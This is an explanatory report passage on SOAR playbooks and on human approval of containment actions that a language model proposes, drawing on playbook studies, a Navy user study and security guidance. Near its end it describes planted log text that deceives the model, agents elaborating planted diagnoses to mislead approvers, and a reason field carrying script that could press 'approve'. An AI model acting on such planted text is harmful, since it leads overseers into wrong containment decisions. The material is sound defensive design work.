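Schlette, Empl and colleagues (2024), in *Do You Play It by the Books?*, collected 1,221 playbooks from 14 sources, mostly makers of SOAR platforms. They also surveyed 147 people who work in security and interviewed nine. A doctoral dissertation, Schlette (2023), in *Collaborative Security with Cyber Threat Intelligence*, includes the manuscript with the detailed results. The researchers sorted the playbooks' 16,821 steps by purpose:

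| Kind of step | Share of steps | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 30.8% | Choose a branch or start another playbook |
| Investigation | 27.5% | Look up a suspicious address |
| Data handling | 22.3% | Extract an address from a report |
| Tickets and messages | 13.9% | Open a case or notify a colleague |
| Countermeasures | 5.5% | Block an address or quarantine a machine |

The median playbook has ten steps, but playbooks contain less than one countermeasure on average. A catalogue of containment actions therefore covers a small part of what playbooks do. The request to isolate WS-0417 specifies one countermeasure, but the playbook that executes it would probably also look up the machine, open a ticket, tell the owner and record the result. Any of those steps can fail even if the request is correct.

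About 97 per cent of the steps in the collection ran without a person, but vendors publish those playbooks to show what their platforms can automate. In the survey of playbooks inside organisations, 77 per cent of respondents reported playbooks written as text and only 39 per cent reported code. Respondents used them more often for documentation (80 per cent) than for automation (53 per cent).

A model that can act only through playbooks can't use a checklist on a wiki page, because the executor can't run it. Before software can follow a phishing procedure that includes "contact the mail team if several users are affected", the SOC has to define "several" and decide whom to contact at night.

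Ready-made playbooks often need adapting. Forty per cent of respondents used playbooks from outside their organisation, and all of them had modified those playbooks. One interviewee complained that shared playbooks "never fit the organizational context". The respondents' malware playbooks also varied widely in length, with an average of 10.2 steps and a standard deviation of 7.9. Two companies could therefore have playbooks with the same name that do quite different things, so a model's success with one company's `contain_malware` is weak evidence of how well it would do with another's.

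### When responders leave the playbook

Schlette and colleagues found several reasons in their interviews why a response may not follow the usual procedure, but they didn't follow responders through live incidents and count the steps they skipped. Most of the nine interviewees worked for large multinational companies with headquarters in Germany, so smaller organisations may have other reasons.

Some interviewees described handling incidents "off-process" when they affect business-critical systems or accounts. One company has a crisis mode with its own team and standing contracts with outside forensic firms. Another interviewee said that responders sometimes have to act without explicit permission. A playbook that accepts requests from a model needs a switch that sends every request to the crisis team during crisis mode. Otherwise, the model and the team could work on the same machines without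 coordinating.

Companies may also choose to watch a sophisticated intruder before removing them. An interviewee said his organisation investigates for longer when it thinks there is more to learn. Isolating a single workstation could alert the intruder, who might then switch to machines the SOC hasn't found. The validator could check a list of machines under observation, but that list would be valuable to the intruder, so few people should be able to read it.

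In other cases the SOC doesn't control the system. One interviewee's team only advises, because business units or outside companies run the infrastructure. Another team notifies cloud providers by email. In such cases an executor has no credential to use, so it can only send a message and start a timer for the reply. Companies can also restrict who handles an incident. At one company, only incident handlers in the United States may work on incidents that affect US military contracts, so an escalated request has to reach one of them rather than the first person available.

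One response team in the interviews wanted to keep working when no domain controller was available. The same precaution applies to the executor, because if it logs in through the company's domain controller, an attack on that server would also disable the automated response.

### Six SOAR platforms in the hands of analysts

Bridges, Rice and colleagues (2022), in *Testing SOAR Tools in Use*, describe what they call the first hands-on user study of SOAR platforms. The US Navy funded the study as part of a competition with a $750,000 prize. Twenty-four people took part, 21 of them from four Navy SOCs, and spent more than 200 hours on investigations in a simulated network. They worked both with and without six commercial platforms, which the competition's rules keep anonymous.

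The platforms' makers received the scenarios and written procedures in advance and built their own playbooks. This made the test favourable to fixed playbooks, and the playbooks did very well on routine work. An analyst working by hand took about 15 minutes to fetch a suspicious file from the EDR system, look up its score on a public malware-scanning site, classify it and tell the EDR system what to do. With a playbook, this became almost instantaneous. Across all the scenarios, four of the six platforms reduced investigation time, and none increased it.

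However, tickets from all six platforms were less accurate and complete than those that analysts filled in by hand. The same platform sometimes filled in a field for one investigation and left it empty for the next. Bridges and colleagues suspect that analysts trusted the automatic entries even though nobody had set up the platforms to be as thorough as a person.

In the design where the language model proposes actions, the validator reads some ticket records, so an error in a ticket can lead to a wrong decision. For example, if a playbook preserves a disk but fails to log it, the validator will block any attempt to wipe the machine.

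The researchers also cut the internet connection and started a malware investigation on each platform:

| Result | Platforms |
|---|---|
| Finished and warned about the failed lookups | 1 |
| Started, then stalled with an error message | 2 |
| Started, then stalled without one | 1 |
| Finished with a wrong result | 1 |
| Could not start, because it ran in the cloud | 1 |

A wrong result is the most worrying of these because nobody would know to investigate it. A playbook can produce a wrong result by treating a missing answer as a clean one. For example, a playbook that counts how many scanners flagged a file might start at zero, receive no reply and classify the file as harmless. Because the playbook is deterministic, it will repeat this mistake every time the connection fails. Each lookup therefore needs three possible results: yes, no and unknown.

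Analysts tended to do slightly worse with the platforms they preferred, so their opinions were a poor guide to quality. Before the test, they named automation as the feature they wanted most, but afterwards several worried about having too much of it. One asked for a way to double-check a ticket before the platform closed it. The senior analysts recommended automating data collection and pausing for a person at the steps that need judgement.

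Most of the participants came from one navy. The makers had only 13 working days to prepare, so a SOC that tunes a platform over months might get better tickets. It would also have to cope with network changes, which the experiment didn't include.

### The work of keeping playbooks current

One participant in the Navy study expected to spend considerable time updating and maintaining playbooks. In 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the Australian Signals Directorate and other partners warned that neither SIEM nor SOAR platforms are "set and forget" tools. The warning appears in their guide for practitioners, one of three documents presented in CISA's *Guidance for SIEM and SOAR Implementation*.

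The Australian Signals Directorate says an organisation that runs its own SIEM or SOAR platform should expect to dedicate several full-time staff to it. The organisation may also need lawyers, and developers who know how an action affects in-house software, to help decide which responses to automate. An expensive platform may sit unused if staff lack the confidence or skill to maintain it. The directorate considers SOAR platforms usually unsuitable for organisations without an established SIEM or an experienced security team.

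That advice applies at least as strongly when a model makes the requests. An organisation short of analysts has the most to gain from a model that reads alerts, but it is also the least likely to have a current asset register and someone who can write a validator's policy. It would probably do better to start by letting the model write summaries while people take the few urgent actions by hand.

The guidance gives examples of faults in log collection that would also affect the validator. If a company sends logs from only ten of its twelve directory servers to the SIEM, the model can't detect an attack on the other two, and the validator can't find evidence for a request that concerns them. Different products may also use different names for the same field, such as `src_ip` and `sourceAddress`, so a check written for one name will find nothing in logs that use the other.

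Time zones can cause a subtler fault. If the validator accepts only events less than 30 minutes old and a branch office's logs arrive with timestamps an hour behind, every event from that office will look too old. The validator will then refuse every request to isolate the office's machines, and an analyst who looks only at the refusals might blame the model.

A playbook can become wrong when the business changes, even if nobody edits it. Schlette and colleagues give the example of a company that expands into another country, where the law may require extra reporting steps. Replacing a product can have a similar effect. If the company installs a new firewall but leaves the old one running for a few weeks, a `block_ip` playbook may still send its command to the old device and receive a success code, even though the traffic now passes through the new one.

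One of the guidance's maintenance principles is to test performance. For containment, the SOC could keep a spare workstation and have the playbook isolate it every week, check from the network that it is unreachable, and release it. This would reveal an expired credential or a changed interface before an incident does. The test would not detect a wrong tier in the register for another server, so somebody still has to compare the records with the network.

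### Containment short of isolation

Commercial security products, such as Microsoft's endpoint software, already have the isolation, exclusion and release functions the executor needs. Microsoft's documentation doesn't show how often the exclusions prevent a mistake or how often a release fails.

Vendors have also begun to recommend milder first steps. In a webcast covered by SC Media, Dan Brostron of Palo Alto Networks argued that quarantining a machine or disabling an account is very disruptive when the detection is wrong. He prefers playbooks that reduce the user's privileges, require another login factor, or place the machine in a restricted "risk state" while an analyst investigates. He said two of his company's products work this way, but SC Media's account includes no error rates.

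The idea fits typed requests well because it makes the wait for approval less dangerous. Suppose a model asks to isolate the payroll server, and policy requires a person to approve. The playbook could immediately remove administrator rights from the suspicious account and require a second login factor, then page someone to approve the isolation. An intruder may then lose the rights needed to reach other machines before the approver has opened the alert, while a mistaken request means an employee has to confirm a login.

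The program beaconing from WS-0417 may need no special rights to keep receiving commands and copying the accountant's files, so reducing privileges might not stop it. Reducing privileges is a good substitute for isolation when the danger is a stolen account, but a weak one when malware is already sending data out.

### What the approver sees

Approval is supposed to catch the valid but harmful requests that code can't recognise. Whether it does depends largely on what the playbook shows the person. Imagine a request to isolate PAY-02, a payroll server, presented like this:

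```
Request:  isolate PAY-02 for 4 hours
Reason:   Confirmed command-and-control traffic. Isolate at
          once to prevent theft of payroll data.
```

Most people would approve it, since refusing means overruling a confident warning with no information of their own. The same request could look quite different if the playbook filled in the screen from its own lookups:

```
Request:   isolate PAY-02 for 4 hours
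Machine:   payroll server, payment run in progress until 17:00
Observed:  30 connections to 198.51.100.7, one per minute
Program:   signed, installed today, also on 212 other machines
Ticket:    CHG-3188, new inventory program, approved
```

The second version suggests a software rollout, though an intruder could have tampered with the new program before the company distributed it. The approver can now ask the IT department about the rollout. The model's reason can appear below these facts or after the approver has made a first judgement.

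A well-written reason can mislead even when most of it is true. In tests by Pasquini and colleagues, agents added correct details to planted diagnoses. An approver who verifies one such detail may then trust the rest.

ASIS International's *The Authority Gap* defines automation bias as the tendency to assume that a machine's reasoning is better than one's own. It argues that this bias removes much of the value of human review, and that people should audit the rules and limits instead of each transaction. In the Navy study, analysts let incomplete automatic tickets through, which is consistent with this concern. But they were documenting investigations, not approving containment, so the study doesn't show how often an approver would accept a wrong isolation.

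The number of requests matters as well. Suppose an analyst receives 60 approval requests in an eight-hour shift. Checking the original evidence takes four minutes per request, or four hours in all. Reading only the reason and clicking takes perhaps 20 seconds per request, or 20 minutes in all. If nearly all the requests are right, the quick method will seem to work for a long time.

A SOC can test how carefully its approvers check requests by occasionally inserting a harmless practice request with a flaw that the evidence reveals, such as a log entry from a different machine, and recording how many people notice. The playbook must never execute a practice request, even if an approver accepts it.

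### Which actions need a person

Some security companies argue that people should approve much less. *Humans Can't Keep Up With AI Agents And Shouldn't Try* (Witts, 2026) reports that Google Cloud's chief operating officer told an industry conference that keeping a human in the loop is too slow for many defensive processes when the attacker uses AI agents. He said a breach can now take as little as thirty seconds. Google sells security software, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the point about delay holds for any fast attack. Slankamenac, who sees a place for approval, told IT-Online that requiring a click for every step brings back the delay that automation was meant to remove. He would have people use their judgement to set the policy and make the decisions with serious consequences.

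In *The Security Autonomy Matrix*, Zeltser (2026) proposes that a security leader make a table with a row for each workflow in which an AI system's mistakes could be damaging or hard to reverse. The row records how independently the system may take each kind of action, who answers for it, where a person can approve or reverse an action, what harm remains possible, and what would reopen the decision. In a summary for SANS, a security training organisation, Zeltser recommends deciding on approval by comparing how far the damage from a mistake would spread with how quickly somebody can undo it.

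Applied to typed requests, the rule might give these results:

| Request | Harm if it is wrong | Can the SOC undo it? | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate an ordinary workstation | One person can't work | Usually within minutes | No |
| Isolate the payroll server | Staff are paid late | The connection, but not the missed deadline | Yes |
| Quarantine an email | Somebody gets it late | Yes | No |
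| Delete an email permanently | Somebody never gets it | Perhaps not | Yes |
| Wipe a disk | Data and evidence are lost | Only what is in a backup | Yes |

The two email rows follow Zeltser's example. An agent can handle routine removals alone if it moves suspected phishing messages to a quarantine from which an administrator can restore them. Making the catalogue action reversible in this way removes the need for many approvals, which seems better than asking tired people to review requests more carefully.

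The payroll row shows why the term "reversible" should be applied carefully. Software can reconnect a server in seconds, but it can't recover the hours the server was disconnected. The policy should therefore account for what the machine is doing at the time as well as the type of action.

Under Zeltser's scheme, each grant of autonomy also expires on a set date and is reconsidered sooner if the model changes significantly. A validator can enforce both rules if each row of the policy includes an expiry date and a model version. It can then return "escalate" for any request that arrives after that date or comes from another version. Without such a check, a written policy depends on people remembering it, and many organisations have no policy. Zeltser cites a 2026 SANS survey in which 41 per cent of organisations reported using generative AI for security tasks under a strict policy, while 39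 per cent described informal use with no policy.

He also suggests that an agent should earn more autonomy through a good record and lose it after mistakes, for example after removing two legitimate messages in a quarter. A busier playbook will reach a fixed limit like this sooner, even at the same error rate. If a playbook isolates ten machines a day and one isolation in a hundred is wrong, it will make about nine mistakes in a quarter and reach a limit of two in about three weeks. The SOC has to decide whether to limit the number of mistakes or the rate.

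A good record is also weak evidence that a model can withstand deliberate attacks. A model may handle 500 ordinary alerts correctly because nobody tried to deceive it, much as a log source can build up a high trust score before an attacker uses it. Teams deciding whether to remove an approval step should consider how the model performs in tests with text planted to deceive it.

### The executor as a target

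The executor holds the credentials in place of the model, so it has access to many systems. The platforms in the Navy study had to connect to the SIEM, the EDR system, the ticketing system and outside services. The countermeasures in Schlette and colleagues' collection also act on firewalls and the directory that manages user accounts. An intruder who takes over the executor could use all these connections without sending a request to the validator.

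This risk is new only if the SOC installs a SOAR platform to support the model, which creates a new target. A SOC that already runs one has the credentials in place, and the model only adds another source of requests. Even with a new platform, keeping the credentials there is usually safer than giving them to the model. Anyone who can write to a log can try to deceive the model, whereas taking over the executor normally requires a software flaw or a stolen login, and ordinary security work can address both.

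An intruder who has the executor's credentials can call the EDR system directly and bypass the validator's limits, such as a cap of ten isolations an hour. Some limits should therefore be built into the tools themselves. The account that isolates machines shouldn't also be able to run scripts on them, and the EDR system should refuse to isolate domain controllers, whichever account makes the request. Separate executors for the firewall, the endpoints and the identity system would keep one break-in from exposing all three, but would mean more software to maintain. The servers that run the executors should count as Tier-0 assets.

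Anyone who can edit a playbook can use its credentials by adding a step, so an attacker could use a shared playbook to get into a SOC's systems. Schlette and colleagues found that shared playbooks typically rely on plug-ins and other software that connect the platform to outside services. A SOC that imports a phishing playbook may therefore be importing code that will run on the platform that holds its passwords. Someone other than the importer should review the playbook, and the SOC should first run it with credentials for a test network.

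The remaining route for an attacker is the request itself. Command templates protect the fields that reach a shell, but the same text may pass through other programs. If the `reason` field contains web-page code and the approval screen displays it without neutralising it, the code would run in the approver's browser and might press the approve button with that person's authority. A similar fault can occur when a playbook evaluates text in curly brackets as a formula. The model may pass on such code without understanding it, simply by quoting a log line in which an attacker wrote it. The playbook should handle every field as plain text wherever it appears, including in tickets, emails and reports that people open long after the incident.
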